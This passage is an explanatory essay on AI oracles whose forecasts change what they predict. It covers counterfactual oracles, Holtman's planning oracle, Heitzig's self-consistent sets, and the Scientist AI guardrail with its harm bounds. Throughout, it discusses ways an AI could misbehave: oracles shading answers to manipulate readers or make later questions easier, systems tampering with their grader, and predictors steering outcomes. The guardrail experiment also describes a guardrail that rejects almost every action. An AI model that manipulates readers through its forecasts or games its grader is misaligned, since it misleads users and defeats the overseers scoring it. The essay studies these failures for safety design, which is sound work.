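*Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, a post by AI researcher Paul Christiano on Arbital, discusses the second condition. Developers normally collect their data, train a system and then release it. By then the data may be out of date, or may contain accidental patterns that do not hold in use. If any live question may become a training example, and the system cannot tell which ones will, the questions it trains on cannot differ noticeably from those it answers for users. Christiano concludes that a system that behaves well on the training questions must also behave well on users' questions. He expects less demanding methods to be enough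 in most cases and values this one mainly as a model for thinking about extreme cases.

The guarantee covers average behaviour, which may not be enough if a single answer could do great damage. Suppose a system gives a disastrous answer to one question in 10,000. At an erasure rate of 1 per cent, there is a 99 per cent chance that users will read the first such answer before training can correct the problem.

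Christiano applies the same idea to machines that act. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, a system consults a person with a very small probability each time it is about to act. Otherwise, it does what it predicts the person would have told it to do if consulted. The rare consultations provide the training data for these predictions.

### When someone asks a second oracle

The cases in which an oracle's answer is erased are useful only if users don't get a replacement answer. Users who lose an answer may ask another oracle, which changes the answer the first one should give.

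Suppose the company would make a profit of 6 if nobody read a forecast, and users always ask a second oracle when the first oracle's answer is erased, but give up if the second answer is erased too. The second oracle is scored only when nobody reads either forecast, so it answers 6. When people read that answer, the profit rises to 7.8. The first oracle is scored only when its own answer is erased, and in nearly all of those cases people read the second oracle's forecast of 6, so the first oracle's best answer is about 7.8. This correctly predicts the profit after an erasure, but not the profit if nobody read a forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure.

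Rubi and Johannes doubt that people would respect the erasure. Operators will want all their answers, and may rephrase the question or break it into parts. Answers to related questions can reveal much of what the erasure was supposed to hide.

The ban also cannot bind other organisations. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about the price of semiconductors. In the cases where one oracle is scored, people can still read the other's forecast. With the company from the experiment, if one oracle forecasts 6, the other should forecast 7.8. The first should then forecast 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 7.8 = 8.88, and so on until both forecast 10.5 (ignoring the rare cases in which both lose their answers). So even though each organisation has followed the design, their oracles reach the same forecast as a single oracle looking for a number that would still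 be right after publication.

A comment on Wei Dai's post suggests that everyone use the same random draw as a partial remedy. Both answers would then disappear together, and the best forecast would return to 6. This requires rivals to cooperate, and it works only for the oracles that take part.

One could instead ask what would happen in a world where nobody could build an oracle. Rubi and Johannes think only this would fully remove the problem, but they know of no way to train a system on such a world, because no random draw can produce one. The system's forecasts would also be less useful the more that world differed from ours. Rubi and Johannes suggest asking instead what would happen if a much simpler oracle, with a fixed set of probabilities, had given the answer, so that people would have no missing answer to replace.

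### Which predictor training produces

Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument applies to an oracle that maximises its reward on one question at a time. Shutting the oracle down after each answer is meant to enforce this, but the system that answers the next question may be a near-identical copy. If training produced a system that aimed for low error over many questions, it could give a slightly worse answer now to make later questions easier. It would have many chances to do this, because people would read most of its answers.

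Some training methods would encourage this kind of manipulation. In the comments on Wei Dai's post, a user called Ofer describes a method that leaves a system unchanged after each success and randomises all its settings after each failure. Suppose one system succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and another succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time because its answers make later questions easier. The first lasts about 10 questions on average and the second about 1,000, so developers are likely to end up with the manipulative system.

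Christiano replies that this method rewards total performance and ignores the boundaries between questions, whereas most common methods are known to come at least close to optimising each episode separately. Ofer later agreed that the argument does not carry over to gradient descent, the standard method, which adjusts a system's settings to reduce the error on the current example. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, still thinks the failure is plausible, because systems that optimise beyond the current question may be simpler or easier for training to find. Wei Dai answers that gradient descent should keep pushing such a system towards shorter horizons. Rubi and Johannes think it is at least plausible that training produces systems that optimise only for the current question by default, but say that current methods can neither guarantee nor check this.

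In a related dispute, Alex Turner objects that the grader that computes the score is a physical machine, which the oracle might find a way to influence. He thinks making the grader hard to hack is much the same as trying to lock a dangerous system in a box. Wei Dai's first reply is that the grader can be extremely simple, since it only has to measure the distance between two stored numbers. Christiano adds that gradient descent does not itself optimise for hacking the grader, so the danger would have to come from an aim the system acquired during training.

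Wei Dai then finds the problem harder than it first appeared. One system might try to reduce its true error, the distance between its answer and the outcome, and another might try to reduce the number the grader records. They behave identically until one has a chance to tamper with the grader, so developers can't tell them apart by their scores in normal training. Even the first system might try to change the outcome to match its answer if it could. The developers want a system that reduces the true error while treating the outcome as something it cannot affect, which Wei Dai calls a rather unnatural kind of agent for training to produce.

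Rubi and Johannes call a system "consequence-blind" if it ignores the effects of its own forecast when choosing what to forecast. An oracle that predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer isn't necessarily consequence-blind. They compare it to someone asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight, who may choose an answer to impress real friends even though the question is about a fictional world. An oracle with no information about people reading its answers would be safer, but removing that information from a capable system is difficult and might make its forecasts worse.

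The random draw provides some protection because the oracle must answer before it knows whether anyone will read the answer. Distorting a forecast to influence readers lowers its score whenever the draw selects that forecast for scoring. The protection is weakest for questions with many equally accurate answers, such as a request for a written explanation, because the oracle could choose among them for their effect on readers without losing any reward.

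The critics dispute the design's assumptions but have not refuted the calculation behind it. If a system pursues the specified reward, one question at a time, and the erased cases are free of its influence, it gains nothing from a self-fulfilling forecast. Still, the objections are substantial enough that Wei Dai seems right to call Armstrong and O'Rourke's description of their oracles as "both safe and useful" wrong or misleading. More recently, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the effects of a system's published answers out of its training altogether by training it on a fixed set of data.

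### Holtman's planning oracle

Holtman also has the oracle predict what would happen if nobody read its answer, but without erasing any real answers. His system uses two models. The learning world represents the real world, where people see the oracle's answers on a screen. The planning world uses what the system has learned about how the world works, but people in it always see a blank screen. The system finds the answer that would best predict events in the planning world, then displays that answer in the real world.

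Users who ask 1,000 questions now get 1,000 answers. The developers also specify directly which world the oracle should predict, instead of hoping it learns this from training on erased cases. The unread case has a probability again because the planning world assigns it one, but the system has to predict how people respond to a blank screen, and its records contain no blank screens. Holtman acknowledges this difficulty and describes Armstrong and O'Rourke's random erasures as a kind of exploration that solves it.

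He also suggests a way for the system to learn without occasions when people read no answer at all. To forecast a company's profit, it could learn from occasions when people had read only an unrelated forecast, such as one about rainfall, which told them nothing about the profit. This assumes that people who have read about rainfall behave like people who have read nothing, which is reasonable for many questions but may fail if a missing profit forecast itself makes investors nervous. The second-oracle problem also remains, since people in the planning world might respond to a blank screen by asking someone else.

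The fictional companies show how the planning model could go wrong. Suppose a system has seen only published forecasts and has learned exactly how they affect profit, which is 70 per cent of its unread value plus 60 per cent of the forecast. If the system treats a blank screen as a forecast of zero, it will predict a profit of 4.2 for the company that would actually make 6. More published forecasts would not reveal the mistake, but a few real erasures would. Developers could therefore use Holtman's model for most answers and occasionally erase one to check the model.

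## AI forecasts that must hold once they are read

A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast. Heitzig objects that anyone reading the forecast is not in that situation, so if the outcome depends on what readers believe, the forecast is about the wrong situation.

### A firm that needs credit

Suppose a firm has a 0.4 chance of success if nobody publishes a forecast. If an oracle announces a success probability of p, lenders and customers react, and the chance becomes 0.3 + 0.5p. This formula is the firm's reaction function, which gives an event's probability once people know the forecast.

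A counterfactual oracle announces 0.4. The firm's chance then rises to 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, so the forecast is out of date as soon as people read it. A self-consistent answer is one that is still correct after it is announced, so the announced probability p must satisfy p = 0.3 + 0.5p. The only solution is 0.6.

A supplier is deciding whether to let the firm buy on credit. Agreeing gains it 10 if the firm succeeds and loses it 10 if the firm fails, so it should agree if the chance of success is at least 0.5. The supplier is too small for its decision to affect the firm. It refuses if the oracle announces a 0.4 chance of success, and agrees if the oracle announces 0.6, with an expected gain of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

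This supplier loses nothing by refusing after an announcement of 0.4, because the true chance is then exactly 0.5, its break-even point. But a supplier who would profit at any chance above 0.45 would also refuse, and would miss out on an expected profit. Someone who knew the reaction function could calculate the true chance from the announced one. But if every reader did this, the function would no longer describe how they react.

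Scoring the oracle on published forecasts would not produce 0.6 either, for the same reason that it favoured the bankruptcy forecast. The expected squared error is 0.3 − 0.1p, which is lowest at p = 1, even though the firm's chance would then be only 0.8. Developers who want a self-consistent forecast have to ask for one explicitly.

### Why there can be several answers

Scholars argued for decades about whether anyone can correctly predict social events in public, since people may respond to the prediction. Heitzig recounts that in 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani and, separately, Simon used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that a correct public prediction can exist. The argument is simple for a single probability. If the oracle announces 0, the event's actual probability cannot be lower than the forecast, and if it announces 1, the actual probability cannot be higher. So if the actual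 probability changes continuously with the forecast, the two must be equal for some forecast from 0 to 1.

A self-consistent forecast may not exist if the probability of the outcome jumps as the forecast changes. Suppose a dam will fail with probability 0.9 unless engineers repair it, and with probability 0.1 if they do. They repair it whenever the oracle puts the probability of failure at 0.5 or more. Any forecast below 0.5 leads to a probability of 0.9, and any forecast of 0.5 or more leads to 0.1, so no forecast equals the probability that results from it.

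There may also be more than one self-consistent forecast. For Heitzig's founder, whose investors also read the forecast, announcing 0.1 makes her startup's probability of success 0.1, announcing 0.8 makes it 0.8, and announcing 0.9 makes it 0.9. The forecast of 0.8 is unstable. A forecast slightly above 0.8 produces a probability slightly higher than itself, so an oracle that kept revising its forecast to match the resulting probability would move up to 0.9. If it started slightly below 0.8, it would move down to 0.1.

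Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected squared error, 0.09, but the startup will probably fail if the founder is given the first and succeed if she is given the second. Choosing a forecast is therefore a decision about her future, and her question includes no criterion for making it. Heitzig worries that a capable system could use this freedom to pursue outcomes it prefers, such as a world that is easier to predict.

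### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig proposes reporting a set of probabilities, chosen by a rule fixed in advance. The rule needs to do more than ensure that announcing the set leads to a probability inside it. The set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 can both meet that requirement but don't overlap, so there is no single smallest set to prefer. The whole range from 0 to 1 always meets it too, but gives the founder no information. The requirement also ignores what happens when a reader narrows the set and acts on part of it.

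He therefore proposes a stricter condition, strong self-consistency. Let f(C) be the probability that the event has when readers act on the set C. A set C is strongly self-consistent if

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C },

where C′ stands for any part of C, including all of it and none of it. However readers narrow the set down, the resulting probability must lie in C, and every probability in C must result from some way of narrowing it down. The empty part stands for the case in which the oracle gives no answer.

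The dam example shows how to find the smallest such set. Suppose the engineers act on the highest probability of failure in the set, and do nothing if they get no answer.

1. With no answer, the engineers make no repairs and the probability of failure is 0.9, so the set must contain 0.9.
2. Engineers who act on 0.9 repair the dam, so the set must contain 0.1.
3. Engineers who act on 0.1 alone leave the dam as it is, which gives 0.9 again. Engineers who act on both numbers repair it, which gives 0.1 again.

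The last step adds nothing new, so the answer is the set {0.1, 0.9}. Every strongly self-consistent set must contain both numbers, so this one is the smallest. Heitzig calls it the least fixed point and uses the Knaster–Tarski theorem to prove that one always exists, even when reactions change discontinuously. The proof works because a larger set contains every part of a smaller one, so enlarging a set never removes a possible reaction. If the forecast has no effect on the event, the set contains only the ordinary probability.

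Heitzig assumes that the founder's startup has a 0.4 chance of success if the oracle gives no answer, and that vague answers pull the chance back towards 0.4. The least fixed point then consists of everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because a search that starts from 0.4 moves down towards 0.1, so the founder would not learn that a confident forecast could have come true.

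Heitzig also offers a more even-handed rule, which selects the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the no-answer probability and every self-consistent number. For the founder, this set is the range from 0.10 to 0.90. He leaves open which rule is better. Either rule leaves the oracle no choice, so the designers' choice of rule determines whether the founder hears about the good outcomes. This is still better than letting the oracle choose, because the designers choose once for all questions and other people can inspect the rule.

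### The firm's interval

A set with scattered points is awkward to use, so Heitzig considers an oracle that may report only intervals. He proves that the answer is then easy to find under two conditions. First, the reaction function must be continuous and never fall as the forecast rises, which is true of 0.3 + 0.5p. Second, announcing a range must never produce a probability outside those that the individual values in the range would produce. The firm's formula covers only single forecasts, so suppose readers react to a range as they would to its midpoint. The range from 0.4 to 0.6 then gives the firm a 0.55 chance, which is between the 0.5 that follows a forecast of 0.4 and the 0.6 that follows a forecast of 0.6. The second condition holds for every other range too.

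The firm's interval must contain 0.4, the probability with no answer. Readers who act on 0.4 bring about 0.5, so it must contain 0.5 as well. Acting on 0.5 brings about 0.55, and each further step halves the remaining distance to 0.6. The interval must therefore run from 0.4 to 0.6. It need not be wider, because no forecast inside it leads to a probability outside it. In general, the interval runs from the no-answer probability to the self-consistent answer reached by repeatedly revising the forecast.

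An interval doesn't give the reader the single probability that an expected-utility calculation needs. The supplier expects to lose 2 at the bottom of the interval and to gain 2 at the top. A cautious supplier might judge the deal by the bottom and refuse, while one who used the midpoint would agree, and the oracle's answer gives no reason to prefer either method. A wide interval can also mislead readers, because people usually take it to mean that the forecaster is unsure, when this oracle may have an exact model of the reaction function.

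Every forecast between 0.4 and 0.6 leads to a chance between 0.5 and 0.6, so the supplier can expect to at least break even by giving credit, however readers interpret the interval. The interval doesn't show this because it starts at 0.4. That value comes only from the case in which the oracle says nothing, and the interval includes the numbers between 0.4 and 0.5 only because it cannot have gaps. Heitzig includes the silent case so that the set is never empty, but for this supplier, this reintroduces the world he objected to.

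To find any of these sets, the oracle must estimate reactions to forecasts it never announces. Heitzig would train a network to predict the event's probability for each possible report and have a separate program search for the right set. Training would then not reward the network for favouring one report over another, as long as no training signal passed back through the search. But only the report the oracle makes leads to an outcome, and he lists this as an open problem. Developers could announce different forecasts at random for similar firms and compare the results, though this would mean publishing forecasts they knew to be wrong. They would also have many forecasts to test, since there are 5,151 possible intervals even with probabilities rounded to two decimal places.

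### Bounding harm across several theories

The research organisation LawZero is developing the Scientist AI, which would estimate probabilities without having goals of its own. One intended use is as a guardrail that blocks another AI system's actions when they are too likely to cause harm. The danger is that the guardrail underestimates the probability of harm because it gives too little weight to the true theory of the world. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for estimates that are unlikely to be too low.

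Suppose three theories started with equal prior probabilities, and the evidence so far has produced these posteriors:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The ordinary Bayesian estimate averages over the theories and gives a 0.062 probability of harm. If C is true, the actual probability is nearly ten times that.

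One alternative is to multiply each theory's posterior by its probability of harm and use the theory with the highest product. The products are 0.007, 0.025 and 0.030, so the guardrail would use theory C and its estimate of 0.60. Bengio and colleagues prove that if the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, then after enough of them this estimate will never be lower than the true probability of harm. The posterior of the true theory approaches 1 as evidence accumulates, so another theory can then have a higher product only if it assigns a higher probability to harm. The proof does not establish how many observations are needed.

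Observations are rarely independent when an agent's actions affect what it sees, and the posterior may then never settle on the true theory. However, the probability that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. Bengio and colleagues use this bound to decide which theories the guardrail can safely ignore. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it. Its estimate of the risk is the highest probability of harm under any theory it keeps. The probability that this estimate is never too low is at least 1 − α/P, where P is the true theory's prior.

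If α is 0.1, the guardrail drops theory C, because 0.05 is less than a tenth of the total. The estimate is then 0.10, with a guarantee of 70 per cent. If α is 0.02, the guardrail keeps C and the estimate rises to 0.60, with a guarantee of 94 per cent. Both guarantees require the true theory to be on the list. In a realistic case the priors would differ, and calculating the guarantee exactly would require knowing which theory was true.

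The researchers tested the method on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that exploded if a payout was too high. With a small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the ordinary average. When α was large, it usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50 per cent chance of causing an explosion. The method can therefore increase safety by rejecting more actions, but this experiment gives little reason to think that it distinguishes safe actions from dangerous ones better than averaging does.

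Some theories also remain indistinguishable however much evidence arrives. Under one theory, "harm" in the data means that harm occurred, and under another it means that someone recorded harm. As long as the records are correct, both theories predict the same observations, so the odds between them stay at their prior value. A guardrail with a small enough α would probably keep both theories, and could then reject actions that tamper with the records.

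### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

These bounds assume that the guardrail has the right posteriors. In practice a neural network would have to estimate them, and training might produce a network that gives misleading answers to influence what happens. In *Safety from Honesty*, Bengio and colleagues argue that this is unlikely if nothing in training depends on the consequences of the network's answers.

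Most of the predictor's fixed training data is statements people have made, which the developers label as claims by a particular source rather than as facts. Nobody rewards the predictor for what happens after it releases an answer. If the developers later observe those events, they can add them to a new predictor's training data, but only as ordinary records.

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) want training to be consequence-invariant. Informally, this means that training must proceed in the same way whatever preferences anyone might have about the effects of the predictions. The formal definition uses reshufflings of the possible futures that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for every future toss of a fair coin. A predictor is consequence-invariant if it gives the same probability to an event and its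 reshuffled counterpart. A training process is consequence-invariant if it is just as likely to turn one predictor into another as to turn the reshuffled version of the first into the reshuffled version of the second.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a number that moves up or down by 1 at each step. The chance of moving up equals the predictor's published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4, so any forecast in that range is correct. A predictor could steer the number towards 5 by forecasting a likely rise whenever it was below 5 and a likely fall whenever it was above. A consequence-invariant predictor cannot do this, because it has to treat mirror-image situations alike. If it forecasts a likely rise at 3, it must forecast an equally likely fall at −3, which tends to move the number away from 5. But it could still steer the number towards 0, which is its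 own mirror image. The protection is therefore limited by the symmetries in the situation, and in this example it also depends on a prior that treats all possible forecasts alike.

Bengio and colleagues do not expect every partly trained predictor to have this property, since a network can make lopsided errors by accident. They require it only of the training process. Their overall case for safety rests on these assumptions:

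- The prior allows for the true causal model of the world, and neither the prior nor the choice of data favours a particular outcome.
- The predictor's training error is zero only if its answers match the posterior, and nothing in training rewards the effects of its answers.
- A predictor that matched the posterior exactly would be safe to use behind the guardrail.
- Among untrained predictors with any given level of error, only a tiny fraction R are dangerous.
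- At any given level of error, training multiplies the dangerous fraction by at most a modest factor K.

A predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers through the guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with releasing nothing. These odds come from the posterior, so a predictor whose danger does not show up in the data would not count as dangerous.

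The main theorem bounds the probability of obtaining a dangerous predictor at any stage of training at K × R. If one untrained predictor in a million is dangerous (R) and training multiplies that fraction by at most 1,000 (K), the probability is at most 1 in 1,000. If training can multiply it by a million, the bound is 1 and provides no guarantee. The proof takes a few lines if K is assumed to exist. Bengio and colleagues also prove that the exact posterior is consequence-invariant. The theorem's proof does not use this property, but it is their reason for expecting K to be small. They do not prove that K or R is small, and they acknowledge that nobody can calculate either number directly. They also acknowledge that a search for dangerous predictors could show that R is large but could not certify that it is small.

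Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They imagine a chatbot that could seriously harm 100 people only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 of its messages to each of them. If 1 predictor in 100 makes any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is 10 to the power of −20,000. They present this only as an illustration, and its weak point is the assumption that the errors are independent. A predictor that failed to recognise one kind of manipulation could make all 10,000 errors for the same reason, and the fraction might then be close to 1 in 100. They reply that such a misunderstanding would usually conflict with other things the predictor had learned, and that training would penalise the conflict. This is plausible, but it is an expectation about how networks learn.

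They also consider the objection that a network might develop goals during training even though nothing rewards them. They answer that a network would need the same coordinated errors to pursue a harmful goal, so the theorem already covers this case. They concede that a network could have knowledge it never states. The argument does not cover people who misuse an honest predictor, or several predictors that respond to one another, as rival companies' oracles might.

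### Choosing which forecast to release

For the Scientist AI, Fornasiere and colleagues propose to handle forecasts that affect what they predict by asking the predictor how likely an event would be if the predictor were to output a given number q. Asking this for every q yields the whole reaction function. Heitzig includes their work among proposals that ask only counterfactual questions, but their question supposes that the oracle has given a particular answer, rather than that nobody read the answer. His objection about the wrong world therefore has much less force here. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such questions is still an open problem.

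Bengio and colleagues have the predictor treat a released forecast as an intervention, which can change its probabilities for future events but not for past ones. The predictor then gives one definite probability of the event for each forecast that could be released, and does not need to find a self-consistent forecast itself. A separate program, the scaffold, looks for a forecast q that the predictor would still give if the scaffold released q. For the firm, q is 0.6. When several forecasts qualify, as for the founder, the scaffold chooses among them by written criteria that outsiders can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest predicted probability of harm.

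If no forecast is self-consistent, the scaffold can release the one with the smallest gap between the forecast and the resulting probability. This choice can be arbitrary, as the dam example shows. The smallest gap is at a forecast of 0.5, which leads the engineers to make repairs and lowers the probability of failure to 0.1. If the engineers acted only on forecasts above 0.5, the smallest gap would still be at 0.5, but nobody would repair the dam. A scaffold that put preventing harm first could release 0.51 instead, but that forecast would be deliberately far too high in order to change what people did. The reasons for it would be on record, but readers might not trust the next forecast.

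Heitzig's main criticism is that this design leaves the choice among self-consistent forecasts to human judgement, whereas his rule would leave nothing to choose. He grants that the problem arises in the scaffold, not the predictor, and that the scaffold must release a single output while his rule produces a set. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the prediction that "commits the least about the future". If this means the one closest to even odds, the founder would get 0.8, the precarious answer, which a small error in the estimated reaction function could make wrong. A preference for less harm would give her a more useful forecast than either of Heitzig's sets, but someone would have to decide what counts as harm, and her competitors might disagree.

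### What each design tells the supplier

The designs give the supplier answers to different questions about the same firm.

| Design | What the supplier learns | Answer for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | Chance of success if nobody reads a forecast | 0.4 |
| Self-consistent forecast | Chance of success after this forecast | 0.6 |
| Heitzig's interval | Range from the no-answer chance to the self-consistent one | 0.4 to 0.6 |
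| Scientist AI's predictor | Chance of success after any forecast q | 0.3 + 0.5q |
| 2024 harm bound | Highest chance of failure on any theory still in play | 0.6 |

In the last row, the oracle has announced 0.6 and two theories remain possible. One includes the firm's reaction function and gives a 0.4 chance of failure. The other holds that forecasts make no difference, so the chance of failure is still 0.6. A supplier who relied on this bound would refuse credit.

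The reaction function is the most useful of these answers because it gives the right probability whichever forecast the oracle publishes. The others, apart from the harm bound, follow from it and the no-answer probability. But it is the hardest to estimate, and most readers would not know how to use it. For a supplier who only wants to know whether to give credit, the self-consistent forecast is better, provided only one forecast is self-consistent.

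As with the records from erased forecasts, none of these answers is enough to judge an individual case afterwards. If the firm fails after a forecast of 0.6, the probability that it would have succeeded without the forecast could be anything from 0 to 1.
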